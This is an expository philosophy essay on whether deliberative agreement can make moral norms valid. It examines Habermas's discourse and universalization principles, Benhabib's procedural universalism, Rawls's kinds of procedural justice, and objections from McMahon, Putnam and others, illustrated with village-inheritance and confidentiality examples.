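# Can a deliberative procedure make moral norms valid? Habermas's discourse principle and Benhabib's procedural universalism

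## Norms, validity and kinds of procedure

Discourse ethics is a theory that ties a norm's validity to agreement among the people it affects. A norm is a general rule about what people in a certain kind of situation must, may or must not do, such as "keep your promises" or "do not read other people's letters". The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) presented it as a reworking of Immanuel Kant's ethics that grounds norms in communication. On this view, the people concerned have to settle which norms are right, and a philosopher working alone cannot do it for them. They settle it in a practical discourse, an argument about whether a disputed norm is right, in which all may speak, nobody coerces anybody and only reasons count.

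Habermas (1929–2026) grew up in a family that, as he later described it, adapted passively to the Nazi regime. In his mid-teens he heard the Nuremberg trials on the radio, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes his memory of seeing "that we had been living in a politically criminal system". For the rest of his life he defended the Enlightenment's claim that people can settle questions of right by reasoning together. In the 1960s he defended it against positivists, who confined knowledge to matters of fact, and against "decisionists", who thought that political values are subjective and that leaders can only choose between them or add them up. Later he defended it against Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and others who suspected that supposedly universal morality projects the power of one culture onto the rest. He died in Starnberg, Bavaria, on 14 March 2026.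 NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* mentions the criticism that his account of communication ignores imbalances of power.

Seyla Benhabib (born 1950) is a political philosopher who adopted much of Habermas's theory but also criticized it. In *Situating the Self*, Benhabib (1992) defends universalism, the idea that some moral claims hold for everyone, against communitarian, feminist and postmodernist critics. Communitarians such as Michael Sandel objected that universalist theories describe people without the ties that make them who they are. Feminists such as Carol Gilligan added that the person these theories described was usually a man, and postmodernists such as Foucault and Derrida doubted the whole idea of an autonomous moral subject. Benhabib found "a powerful kernel of truth" in these complaints and wanted a universalism that could accommodate them.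 This led her to disagree with Habermas on one central point. She regards the consensus of all as an illusion and does not make it the goal of moral argument.

### Validity, acceptance, legitimacy and truth

Several different things go by the name of "validity" in ordinary speech, and the debate makes little sense until they come apart.

A norm has social acceptance when people in a group in fact recognise and follow it. (Habermas and Benhabib call this social validity.) For example, a village might have a norm that daughters inherit no land. Parents write their wills accordingly, neighbours disapprove of exceptions, and the daughters themselves expect nothing. An anthropologist could establish this by watching and asking questions, without judging whether the villagers are right.

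A norm is morally valid when it is rightly binding on everyone it addresses, whether or not they accept it. If the norm against beating children is morally valid, it binds even a household where nobody has heard of it. Benhabib thinks that moral reasoning proper starts when people notice that acceptance and moral validity differ, and begin to ask whether a rule holds only because "my parents, the synagogue, my neighbors, my tribe say so" or because it is fair to all. She thinks most of the high cultures in history were capable of raising this question, so she does not treat it as a modern European discovery.

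Legitimacy belongs primarily to laws, decisions and institutions, and entitles them to compliance even from people who think them mistaken. If a parliament debates a fuel tax in public and passes it by a proper vote, a farmer who considers the tax unjust to people without buses still has to pay it. Habermas distinguished legitimacy from moral validity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, his theory of law allows legitimate statutes to rest on fair compromises and on the values of a particular community, neither of which could support a norm meant to bind everybody everywhere. The two are not completely separate, since he also held that a legitimate law must not contradict basic moral principles. Still, showing that the vote was fair helps to establish the tax's legitimacy but does not settle whether the tax is just.

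The truth of a factual statement is different again, because no agreement among chemists could make "Lead is poisonous" true or false. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, denies that norms are true in this way, because he thinks that no moral order exists independently of us for them to correspond to. Many sceptics conclude from the same premise that moral claims cannot be justified at all. Habermas instead holds that the rightness of a norm is analogous to truth: whoever claims that a norm is right takes on a duty to defend it with reasons, and the reasons may turn out to be bad. He acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because the social world is partly made up of its members' intentions, beliefs and practices, whereas the physical world does not depend on anybody's description of it. This leaves room for the thought that agreement could help to make a norm valid, even though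 it could never make a claim about lead true.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

The American political philosopher John Rawls provided the terms for stating that thought precisely. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he sorts procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

Rawls's first example is a cake that several people want to share, where a fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will take any larger pieces first, he gets the largest share he can by cutting equally. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. Everyone knows what a fair division is before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to produce it, provided that the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thinks that such cases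 are rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, because the court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result. Even if the court follows the law carefully and nobody lies or is negligent, it may still convict an innocent person. The phrase "miscarriage of justice" makes sense only because the facts about the crime do not depend on the verdict.

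Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice. If people bet voluntarily, each bet has an expected gain of zero and nobody cheats, then any resulting distribution of the money is fair, or at least not unfair. There is no correct distribution independent of the game, so in this case, unlike the other two, the procedure itself makes the outcome just.

Rawls holds that a pure procedure makes its outcome fair only if someone actually carries it out, a condition that matters a good deal for Habermas. Almost any distribution of the players' money *could* have resulted from fair bets, including one in which a single player holds everything. If that possibility were enough, a thief could justify keeping stolen money by pointing out that he might have won it. The players must also have entered the bets under fair conditions, and when Rawls applies the idea to the distribution of income, he requires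 a just constitution and just economic institutions in the background. A pure procedure therefore produces just outcomes only if some justice is already in place.

Habermas's two principles, D and U, depend on what everyone affected *could* accept, and at first sight this is just the wording that Rawls rules out for a pure procedure. The comparison with gambling is a little unfair, because the outcome of a bet is a matter of chance, while the outcome of an argument is supposed to depend on reasons, which narrow down what people could agree to. But if good reasons decide which agreement people would reach, they begin to look like a standard separate from the procedure, and moral argument begins to look like a trial. Habermas replies that the participants can also dispute what counts as a good reason, so the features of the argument itself must ultimately explain why its results deserve a presumption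 of validity. Whether that reply works is one of the main disputes between his defenders and his critics.

### Why one person cannot run the test alone

Kant (1724–1804) had already proposed a procedure for testing norms, the test of universalizability. A person asks whether they could will that the maxim of their action, meaning the personal rule on which they act, become a law for everyone. In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everybody in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them any longer, and the man's own plan would fail. He cannot will his maxim as a universal law, so he must not act on it. Habermas reads the test as a principle of justification, which separates valid norms from invalid ones by whether every rational being could will them. One person can apply the test without consulting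 anyone else.

Habermas objects that Kant addresses the categorical imperative to a single "you", as if each of us could carry out the test privately. But the test has to establish whether everyone could will the norm, each from his or her own perspective. Kant assumed that a person can find this out by imagining himself in everyone else's situation. According to Habermas, this assumption holds only where people live in much the same conditions and want much the same things, because only then does my guess about your interests come close to your own view of them.

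A hospital might propose an autopsy after every unexplained death. A doctor there imagines herself as the bereaved relative and decides she would want to know the cause. She has reasoned honestly and universalized correctly, but she may still have missed what the norm means to a family whose religion forbids cutting the body. Imagining herself in their position does not help much, because she brings her own understanding of death to it. The family therefore has to be able to tell her what the norm means to them, and she has to be able to reply.

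Habermas therefore replaces the private test with a public one. Thomas McCarthy, introducing Habermas (1990), *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, describes the change as a move from Kant's solitary consciousness to a community of people in dialogue, and insists that arguments in a theorist's head cannot substitute for real ones. The same complaint applies to Rawls, who derives his principles of justice from an "original position", an imagined choice by people who do not know what place in society they will occupy, because one person can think that choice through alone. The social psychologist G. H. Mead came nearer to what Habermas wanted with his "ideal role-taking", in which whoever judges a norm takes up the position of everyone it would affect. Habermas keeps the role-taking but has all the participants do it together, in actual discussion.

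Nobody can assemble everyone whom a norm affects, and some of them are not yet born, so Habermas lets participants speak for the absent by imagining their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the critics' objection that a conversation between two people who imagine everybody else hardly differs from one person doing the same. This seems to show that Habermas needs the imagination he criticises in Kant, but it is less clear that it makes real conversation unnecessary. In the hospital case, the family can correct the doctor's picture of them, which is an advantage even if future families cannot do so. However, Habermas wanted real conversation to offer more than an advantage of degree.

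Habermas gives two reasons for real argument. The first concerns knowledge. Other people know things about their interests that I do not, so I am likely to get those interests wrong. The second concerns freedom. Habermas holds that nobody else can give my "yes" or "no" for me, and that people bound by a norm should be able to see themselves as its authors. An infallible mind-reader could overcome the first problem by knowing exactly what everyone would say, but the second would remain because nobody would actually have said it.

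These reasons fit different items on Rawls's list. If the problem with solitary reasoning is that it can go wrong, then there is a right answer to be found, and discussion helps in the way cross-examination does in court. If the problem is that nobody else can consent on my behalf, then the agreement itself seems to contribute to a norm's validity, much as actually playing the game contributes to the fairness of the result in gambling. Habermas uses both kinds of language within a few lines, describing practical discourse as "a cooperative search for truth" and also as a guarantee that any agreement reached under its conditions is right.

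### The question and the possible answers

Suppose everyone affected by a norm has discussed it on equal terms, with good information and without pressure, and they all accept it. Does their agreement make the norm valid, or only show that it is valid?

On the constitutive reading, agreement under the right conditions makes a norm valid, and moral argument is a pure procedure. This explains how moral norms can be valid without a moral order independent of us. It also makes it hard to say that people who met all the conditions agreed on something wrong.

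On the epistemic reading, the agreement is evidence that the norm is valid on other grounds. A real discussion would then be like a trial, usually reliable but sometimes mistaken. An ideal one, with unlimited time and no ignorance, might be more like cutting the cake. Error is easy to understand on this view, but it is harder to say what the other grounds are and why we should still need everyone's agreement once we know them.

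Habermas thought that moral insight involves both construction and discovery. This view may be a third position or an unstable mixture of the first two.

Benhabib does not expect people to reach the agreement, so she changes the question. In her procedural universalism, a norm's claim to hold for everyone rests on a fair procedure of reasoning and requires neither a fixed list of values nor actual unanimity. She then has to explain how a fair conversation that never ends can support a claim on people who remain unconvinced.

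A sceptic can reject all of this and argue that discussion, however fair, produces social acceptance, or at best a legitimate decision, and that neither amounts to moral validity. Even if the villagers held an exemplary debate about inheritance, with every daughter speaking freely, the sceptic would say that the result showed an outsider only what the village had come to accept.

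## Habermas's two principles, D and U

When a daughter is no longer satisfied with the customary reason for giving the land to her brothers, the other villagers can ignore her, overrule her or argue with her. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discourse as a higher order of communication, in which people stop acting on a shared understanding that has broken down and talk about it in order to repair or replace it. Paying the daughter to drop the subject may end the dispute, but it doesn't count as discourse.

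### The rules of discourse

Habermas sorts the rules of such an argument into three levels. The rules of logic and of consistent usage apply to all reasoning. Rules of sincerity and accountability govern what speakers owe each other: they may assert only what they believe, and if someone asks for a reason they must give one or explain why they will not. The remaining rules keep out force and inequality. For these Habermas borrowed from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy's *Theory of Practical Discourse* (1978). In close paraphrase:

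1. Everyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may prevent a speaker, by external or internal coercion, from using the rights in rules 1 and 2.

The right to express needs lets the daughter begin by explaining that she will have nothing to live on, without first stating a principle. Because rule 3 also covers "internal" coercion, it is much harder to satisfy than it looks. A woman who learned as a child that wanting land is shameful may keep quiet even though nobody in the room would stop her from speaking.

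The list is a sample, and Habermas never published a complete one. In *Communicative Ethics*, he names four features as the most important: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, everyone means what they say, and only the better reasons lead anyone to say "yes" or "no".

No actual meeting fully satisfies these conditions, and nobody could prove that one had. In the early 1970s Habermas spoke of an "ideal speech situation". According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later decided that this phrase wrongly suggested a state that real discussions have to match. He then treated the conditions as presuppositions that participants must make to take their own result seriously. If they discover afterwards that someone was too frightened to speak, they have a reason to reopen the question. Only the participants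 can judge whether they tested the arguments severely, although a neutral observer can check whether the meeting followed its standing orders.

### Four versions of the two principles

The rules describe how people should argue, and D and U connect that arguing to the validity of norms. Habermas published both principles in 1983 and later changed them.

| Version | The principle in close paraphrase | Norms covered | Kind of condition |
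|---|---|---|---|
| D, 1983 | Only norms that win, or could win, the approval of everyone affected as participants in a practical discourse can claim to be valid. | Moral norms, in a broad sense | Necessary |
| U, 1983 | For every valid norm, all affected can accept the effects and side effects that its general observance will probably have on everyone's interests, and they prefer these to the effects of the known alternatives. | Moral norms, in a broad sense | Necessary |
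| D, 1992 | Only those norms of action are valid to which everyone possibly affected could agree as a participant in rational discourse. | All norms of action, legal as well as moral | Necessary, in this wording |
| U, 1996 | A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable effects and side effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. | Moral norms | Necessary and sufficient |

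D specifies who has to be able to agree and in what kind of conversation, but it leaves open what they should consider when they decide. U adds that they should consider what would happen to each person if people generally kept the norm. Habermas compares U to the principle of induction. A chemist who has tested fifty samples of lead needs some principle to get from those samples to a claim about all lead. People in a moral argument similarly need a principle to get from a norm's effects on this person and that person to the claim that it binds everyone. (Benhabib thinks that U is redundant and that D is enough.)

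The 1983 principles give a necessary condition for a norm's validity, but not a sufficient one. A norm fails if one affected group could not accept it, but a norm that everyone could accept might still be invalid for some other reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats D mainly as a way of exposing invalid norms and identifying good candidates for validity. A moral sceptic could accept the 1983 principles and still maintain that no norm is valid, not even one that everybody would accept after a perfect discussion. A sceptic who accepted the 1996 version of U could not maintain this, because that version makes joint acceptability sufficient for validity.

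Even the 1996 version does not explain why acceptability and validity coincide. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but it does not follow that the equal angles make the sides equal. An "if and only if" is therefore compatible with both the constitutive and the epistemic reading of agreement.

The English texts also differ in the words that determine whether agreement is necessary, sufficient or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the D of 1992 with "only those". Ciaran Cronin and Pablo De Greiff, in their introduction to Habermas (1998), *The Inclusion of the Other*, give almost the same sentence with "just those norms", which makes agreement sufficient as well as necessary. In the English translation of the later U, a norm is valid "when" all could accept its effects. Taken literally, "when" states only a sufficient condition, and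 the encyclopedia amends it to "if and only if". If "just those" is the better translation of D, Habermas had made agreement sufficient by 1992, for laws as well as for morality.

Habermas extended D to laws in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy. Until then D had been the principle of discourse ethics in particular. It now became a general principle of impartial justification, neutral between morality and law, and U became the moral principle. Laws leave more room for local custom than moral norms do. A statute on medical secrecy binds people within one jurisdiction, courts enforce it, and the next parliament may amend it, so legislators can draw on their own country's customs when they decide how long a clinic must keep its files. A moral norm about secrets has to be acceptable to people who do not share those customs. In 1983 Habermas had tried to infer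 D from U, but he later tried to infer U from D with the help of further premises.

Habermas changed the content of U between 1983 and 1996. He dropped the comparison with known alternatives and expanded "interests" to "interests and value-orientations". He explains that he wanted to prevent the discussion from marginalizing the world views of particular people or groups. He also expects participants both to empathize and to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and one another, including the language they use to do so. The word "jointly" has caused the most trouble.

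### An example: keeping confidences

In *Lonergan and Habermas*, William Rehg (2012) divides U into three kinds of condition, which can be applied to a norm such as "What is told in confidence may not be passed on." The consensus condition is that everyone whom the norm binds or affects could accept it. The topic condition is that they consider it as a binding requirement for treating people with concern and respect. The process conditions are that the discussion includes everyone with something relevant to contribute, nobody is deceived or self-deceived about the reasons, and all are free to judge them on their merits. Rehg's own example is smoking in public buildings. People make proposals, others find faults in them, and people drop or improve the proposals until no open question remains.

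The confidentiality norm affects at least four groups, and most people belong to each of them at some time. If everyone kept the norm, those who confide could look for help without fear. A man could tell his doctor how much he drinks, and an apprentice could tell a colleague that the foreman bullies her. Those who receive secrets would enjoy more trust, but they would have to live with what they had heard and could not ask anyone for advice about it. The people whom a secret is about would be safer from gossip, but if the secret is an accusation, they could never answer it. Nobody would warn the people who are in danger because of what a secret conceals.

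Suppose a husband has told a friend, in confidence, that he has a serious sexually transmitted infection and does not intend to tell his wife. A woman speaking for anyone in the wife's position might reject the norm of keeping such confidences because, if everyone observed it, people like her would fall ill when a warning could have prevented it. Her refusal is reasoned because she points to a foreseeable effect of general observance, the effect concerns an interest that the others recognise, and her reason would apply equally to the husband if he were the one at risk.

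A gossip columnist might also refuse, because he would lose his income under the norm. Rule 2 allows him to say so, since his income is an interest. But if his only reason is that he would rather keep the money, he is bargaining. Habermas distinguishes the agreement (*Einverständnis*) that a discourse aims at from a contract (*Vereinbarung*), which each party accepts out of self-interest. In a discourse, a reason has to matter to people who do not share the speaker's position. Unlike the wife's reason, the columnist's apparently does not. A critic will ask whether the participants learn from their discussion that health matters more than gossip, or already knew it before they began.

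The wife's objection defeats the absolute norm, so someone proposes an exception for grave danger to another person. A teenager then objects that if he knew the school counsellor might tell his parents, he would never mention his suicidal thoughts, and nobody could help him. The participants narrow the exception so that whoever hears of a grave danger must first urge the person who confided to act, and may then tell only those who can prevent the harm, and only as much as they need to know. Under the 1983 wording, they would also have to compare this version with the absolute ban and with having no rule at all.

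Someone thinking alone could have got part of the way with Kant's test. If everybody passed on secrets whenever it amused them, nobody would confide in others, and the gossip would have nothing to pass on. The gossip's maxim defeats itself, much as the false promise does. But someone reasoning this way would learn nothing about the infected husband's wife or the teenager. An imaginative person could perhaps think of both, though adults are likely to miss the teenager's objection.

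Rehg notes that U justifies norms with only *prima facie* validity, so they bind unless something weightier intervenes. The participants could therefore keep the short rule and leave exceptions to later arguments about particular cases. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that U includes the word "foreseeable" because people with limited time and knowledge must consider typical situations but cannot anticipate every strange one. A secret that endangers a third person is foreseeable, so the participants should deal with it when they justify the norm.

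The hardest objection to the revised norm may come from a Catholic priest who holds that he must never reveal what he hears in confession, even to save a life. He is sincere, and his reason is very different from the columnist's. If his refusal to accept the norm counts, the norm fails U even in its narrower form.

### What is good for all and what is good for us

Habermas's answer to such cases depends on a distinction he introduced at the beginning of the 1990s between moral and ethical questions. Moral questions concern what is equally good for everyone. Ethical questions concern what is good for me, given who I am and want to be, or good for us as a group with a shared history. He also recognises pragmatic questions, which concern the best means to an undisputed end. On this usage, "discourse ethics" is a misnomer, as Habermas conceded, and "discourse theory of morality" would be more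 accurate.

The older Stanford entry gives the example of Tom, who wants to become a doctor. Whether medicine suits his talents and background is an ethical question, and he does not have to show that everybody else should study medicine. Whether anyone in his circumstances may choose medicine is a moral question, and its answer has to hold for everybody. Values also differ from moral norms in form, since a career can be more or less worthwhile, whereas an action either violates a duty or does not. When the two conflict, Habermas holds that no ethical value can outweigh a valid moral norm.

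The same practice can raise both kinds of question. Catholics can ask whether the secrecy of confession is essential to the life of their church, and only people who share or at least understand that life can contribute much to the answer. Others can ask whether someone in danger has a claim to a warning, no matter who knows of the danger. Habermas would let a priest explain what this secrecy means to him, then ask whether the protection he wants could be part of a rule that everyone, including the person in danger, could accept. If it could not, the priest's commitment would remain an ethical value and would have to give way.

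The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Thomas McCarthy deny that anyone can keep the distinction sharp. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their objection, which Benhabib and Matthias Kettner share, values enter into what Habermas counts as a valid moral norm. For example, the revised rule about confidences allows disclosure to prevent grave harm. If neighbours learned that a family's daughter was having a child outside marriage, this would be a catastrophe for some families but not for others. To weigh the norm's effects, participants must first describe them, which requires some idea of what makes a life go badly. McCarthy is especially interested in politics, where moral and ethical considerations become so entangled that people can no longer tell which standard an argument has to meet. Habermas cannot refer such disputes to a further discourse that would sort questions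 into their types, because he rejects the idea of one.

Habermas accepts part of this. He admits a "remnant of the good at the core of the right" and explains it by the ties of solidarity from which morality grew, but he denies that it blurs the distinction between the two. Kettner thinks Habermas draws this distinction by "terminological fiat". Rainer Forst is one of the few who defend it.

Habermas can reply that values are material for a moral discussion and that U filters them. This reply works quite well when people disagree about how to live. The strict family can ask for protection of its privacy, which others may also want, without asking anyone to share its view of marriage. The reply is much weaker when people disagree about whether something is a harm at all, because they must settle part of that disagreement before they can apply the filter. Moral and ethical questions may still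 be distinct, but Habermas also needed people with incompatible ideas of a good life to be able to answer the moral questions together. Putnam and McCarthy have given a reason to expect that they will sometimes fail.

### Actual agreement, possible agreement and speaking for others

Both principles concern what people *could* accept, but Habermas insists that the discussion must be real. In the older Stanford entry's strong version of this demand, a person's moral judgement is fully reasonable only if it comes out of actual discourse with everyone affected, and she must gain their reasonable agreement, not just consult them.

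One way to combine the two is to make actual agreement a condition of validity. Moellendorf (2000), in *Consensus and Cognitivism in Habermas's Discourse Ethics*, reads Habermas this way and argues that the requirement is in tension with his other main commitment, that moral judgements have a content analogous to truth. "Lead is poisonous" was true before any chemist studied it. But if validity requires an actual consensus, then before people had discussed the matter and agreed, neither a norm against beating children nor a norm permitting it was valid.

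For Rehg, by contrast, a norm's full justification depends on what everyone could accept after a rational discourse, while actual discussion determines how confident anyone may be that the norm meets this standard. Someone with an opinion on capital punishment has to suppose that it would survive such a discourse, but she is entitled to suppose this only to the extent that she has actually argued about it with others. This account removes the conflict between the "could" in the principles and the demand for real discussion. It also implies that an undiscussed norm might already be valid, although nobody yet has good grounds for saying so.

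When participants speak for those who cannot attend, such as a patient in a coma, they conduct what Habermas calls an advocatory discourse. The confidentiality norm also requires one, because inviting the infected husband's wife to discuss whether his friend should keep the secret would reveal it. But the norm is general, so other women who found out too late what their husbands had confided to a friend can speak for her from experience. This is much better than having the friend imagine her point of view. Nobody can speak from experience in this way for people who will live two hundred years from now.

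An advocate can therefore supply information and arguments, with varying reliability, but not consent. If Habermas literally means that nobody can answer for another person, an advocate's "yes" on behalf of the unborn is only a prediction of what they would say. In practice, the older Stanford entry concludes, the best we can achieve for many of our norms is a partial justification, based on arguments that have not convinced everybody but that no one has conclusively defeated in discussion with people we regard as reasonable.

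The absence of so many people is the only reason to doubt that such a discussion still differs from solitary reflection. Christopher McMahon raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if all of humanity could meet.

### McMahon's dilemma

U refers to what all could "jointly" accept, but it is unclear what "jointly" adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Discourse and morality* (McMahon 2000) distinguishes two readings. On the weak reading, each person judges separately which norm would satisfy the interests of all, and the judgements coincide. On the strong reading, the participants make a single collective judgement. McMahon thinks that Habermas and Rehg are committed to the strong reading, and that it is incoherent.

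McMahon's first reason is that everyone would have to suspend judgement until everyone else had judged. Suppose that Anna and Boris are the only people affected by a rule for sharing a well. If each must wait for the other's verdict before reaching one, neither can begin. Even if both said "yes", they could just as well both have said nothing, because each answer would depend on the other person's answer and not on what the rule does to the water supply. McMahon concludes that the strong reading leaves people with no reason to judge the norm from their own point of view, which is what Habermas wanted them to do.

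His second reason is that no one could ever break a valid moral norm, because breaking it would make it invalid. If Boris takes more than his share, he no longer shares the collective judgement. The rule then no longer has everyone's agreement and is no longer valid, so Anna cannot accuse him of violating a valid rule.

The weak reading avoids both problems, but it seems to remove Habermas's contrast with Kant. If U requires only that people's separate judgements happen to agree, each person could in principle reach her judgement alone.

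Rehg invites the objection when he writes, in a 1994 passage that he quotes in 2012, that "my doubt must persist so long as you doubt". But he also distinguishes a conclusive justification from an individual's responsible judgement, which answers McMahon's first reason fairly well. Anna can consider the rule and its effects on herself and Boris, and judge that it is right without waiting for him. She has to wait for him and his objections before she regards the matter as conclusively justified, and until then she should treat her judgement as probable. The same is true for Boris. Their provisional judgements rest on the merits of the rule, so there is no circle.

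A defender can answer the point about wrongdoing by distinguishing what people do from what they agree to. Boris may take the extra water and be ashamed of it. Habermas expects this, since he thinks that moral insight motivates people only weakly and that a bad conscience shows them acting against their better judgement. If Boris feels no shame and simply wants more water, his refusal still does not show that he *could not* accept the rule in a discussion that satisfied the conditions. Rehg gives a similar answer about the moral prophet who is right while everyone around him disagrees. The prophet's opponents are typically prejudiced or mistaken about the facts, so their disagreement does not count. This reply relies on possible agreement, so somebody has to decide whose refusal is reasonable, and Boris will probably have his own view on that question.

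The other side of the dilemma is harder to escape. If Anna and Boris each judge on the merits, McMahon can say that they hold two separate judgements that coincide, and that the conversation was only a useful way of reaching them. Rehg replies that they must also *know* that they have reached the conclusion together. This knowledge matters a great deal in practice, since a patient will speak freely only if she knows that her doctor accepts the rule about confidences. But it seems to explain how people come to rely on a norm, which belongs to its social acceptance, rather than what makes the norm right.

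Rehg also argues from the claims that every responsible person has some authority to judge moral questions and that every such person is fallible. He acknowledges that these claims show only that nobody can certify her own judgement as conclusive and that all must submit their judgements to others, not that conclusive justification *consists* in universal agreement. To reach that conclusion, he argues that a person has authority as a judge only insofar as she submits to the judgement of others who have the same authority. McMahon could accept the duty to consult and still reject this step. The two would then disagree about someone who has listened carefully, has no argument left and remains unconvinced. For Rehg, if she is reasonable, her doubt leaves the justification incomplete, whereas on the weak reading the others may conclude that she is mistaken.

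## Do the rules of argument commit us to the principles?

A person can understand D and U and still ask why she should accept them. In the village where daughters inherit no land, an elder might instead hold that a rule is right if the ancestors kept it. In 1983 Habermas thought he could answer the elder without appealing to any moral belief. He argued that just by defending his rule with reasons, the elder had already accepted enough to be committed to U.

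The argument has two premises. The first is that everyone who argues seriously presupposes the rules of discourse, which let all take part on equal terms and rule out coercion. The second is a "weak idea of normative justification", or knowing what it means to give reasons for adopting a norm. Habermas expected U to follow from these premises, and D to follow from U. But as Martínez (2023) points out in *La justificación de la ética del discurso de Habermas*, he never carried out the derivation explicitly. The closest thing to it is a 1996 sketch, in which D has become one of the premises.

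### What a speaker cannot deny

Habermas looks for performative contradictions to find out what people presuppose when they argue. In a performative contradiction, the content of a sentence conflicts with the act of asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the English philosopher G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining but I don't believe it." It may well be raining while I believe that the sky is clear, and a friend could report both facts about me without contradiction. But when I assert that it is raining, I present myself as believing it, and then I deny that I do.

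We can test a rule of discourse by trying to deny it while arguing. Suppose the elder tells a visitor, "We convinced the daughters that the rule is just by threatening to turn them out of the house." He offers their agreement as evidence that the rule is just, but he also mentions the threat that makes it worthless as evidence. Anyone who claims to have convinced others apparently has to presuppose that he did not force them.

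Apel drew a very strong conclusion from cases of this kind. In a 1973 paper he tried to show that the norms of a minimal ethics follow directly from the preconditions of communication, which he called an "ultimate justification". In a later essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990), *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, he describes the basic norm of his ethics as indisputably valid. This norm is that people should settle norms by consensus, as participants in the argument of an ideal community of communication. He argues similarly against conservatives such as Arnold Gehlen, who defended the unquestioned authority of ancient institutions. Apel replies that when Gehlen gives reasons for leaving these institutions unquestioned, he already presupposes the practice of questioning them.

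Habermas, more modestly, holds that the test identifies the rules of discourse but does not justify them, and that no moral norm follows directly from them. He may not always have thought so, since Christoph Lumer reports that in an original manuscript of the 1983 work, Habermas attempted the same thing as Apel.

I cannot sensibly assert Moore's sentence, but it may still be true, which suggests that the modest view is right. Similarly, even if nobody can argue without presupposing that the daughters are entitled to a say, it doesn't yet follow that they are, because an unavoidable presupposition might still be mistaken. Apel can answer that nobody could state this possibility without arguing, and so without making the presupposition again. That is correct, but it shows only that we can't argue without the presupposition.

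### Which arguments carry these presuppositions?

People also reach agreements through discussion without presupposing anything like equal participation. Apel's own example is a mafia whose rival factions agree on rules so that the drug trade can continue undisturbed. The factions make proposals and counterproposals and may reach a stable consensus, but none of them supposes that the addicts should have a say.

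Apel denies that this is ethical reasoning. Each faction is pursuing its own interest and will break the agreement when it can profit from doing so and escape punishment. The agreement also depends partly on what each side can offer or threaten, and the factions can make it at the expense of people who are absent. Apel thinks moral justification requires participants to consider the interests of everyone concerned. Habermas likewise limits the rules of discourse to genuine argument, which he understands as a cooperative search for truth.

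This restriction is reasonable, since a threat is not an argument. But it also limits what a sceptic has to concede. He can bargain with his neighbours all his life without accepting the rules of discourse, as long as he doesn't claim to have convinced them of anything.

People who argue sincerely within a closed circle are a harder case for Habermas than gangsters. The landholding men of the village might debate inheritance honestly, each ready to change his mind if another man gave a better reason. They exclude the daughters because they believe the daughters know nothing relevant. The men do not obviously contradict themselves, because one of Habermas's conditions is that nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded, and they think they have met it.

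He can reply that the daughters might dispute the men's belief, and that the men cannot know whether it is true until they have listened. This is a good reason to hear the daughters, and a man who cared about getting the answer right would find it hard to reject. But it gives them only roughly the standing of witnesses, whom a court hears because they may know something. D requires more, since it makes their acceptance a condition of the rule's validity.

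### From equal speaking rights to equal interests

In a 1996 sketch, Habermas tries to complete the argument by adding the presuppositions of argument to the discourse principle (D). Since nobody is excluded and everyone has the same right to contribute, he argues, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome. Since nobody deceives or coerces anyone, only reasons can lead the participants to accept a norm. And since they assume that they all aim to reach agreement, they can accept it only jointly. Together, these steps are meant to yield the universalization principle (U).

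The doubtful step is from equal rights to *speak* to equal *weight* for everyone's interests. Suppose the whole village, daughters included, now discusses inheritance on equal terms. An elder argues that a family's honour lies in its male line, so sons' interests should count double. He has not lied, threatened anybody or prevented anybody from answering. The rules of discourse ensure that the daughters can reply, but they do not rule out his reason.

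Habermas might appeal to D, because the daughters also have to accept the norm, and presumably they will not accept one that discounts their interests. But if they refuse only because they would lose land, they are bargaining, and D concerns agreement based on reasons. If they refuse because nobody's interests should count for less than anybody else's, they have an excellent reason, but Habermas cannot use it as a premise because it is the principle of equal consideration that he wanted to derive.

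The elder who believes in the ancestors could accept D because, unlike U, it does not mention people's interests. He might expect everyone to agree with him once they understood that the ancestors' word settles the matter, and consider the effects on people's interests irrelevant. To rule out this position, Habermas needs a further premise about what moral norms are for, perhaps that they exist to regulate conflicts of interest fairly. Many people would accept such a premise, but someone can know how to argue without accepting it.

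Habermas's later account of D makes the gap easier to see. Martínez quotes him as saying that D, unlike U, does not contain equal consideration of the interests of all those affected. Apel, Benhabib and the American philosopher Charles Larmore think D already includes U's content. If they are right, U follows from D almost trivially, but then the elder had no reason to accept D without a moral argument. If Habermas is right, the elder can accept D and the rules of discourse and still reject U.

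According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Logi Gunnarsson objects more generally that every version of the argument in Habermas fails. He calls the argument "rationalist" because it tries to reach a substantial moral conclusion from slender premises that even a sceptic must accept. Lumer also finds the move from U to D unclear, and observes that Habermas kept adding stronger premises. According to the encyclopedia, none of Habermas's critics and almost none of his followers believe the derivation works.

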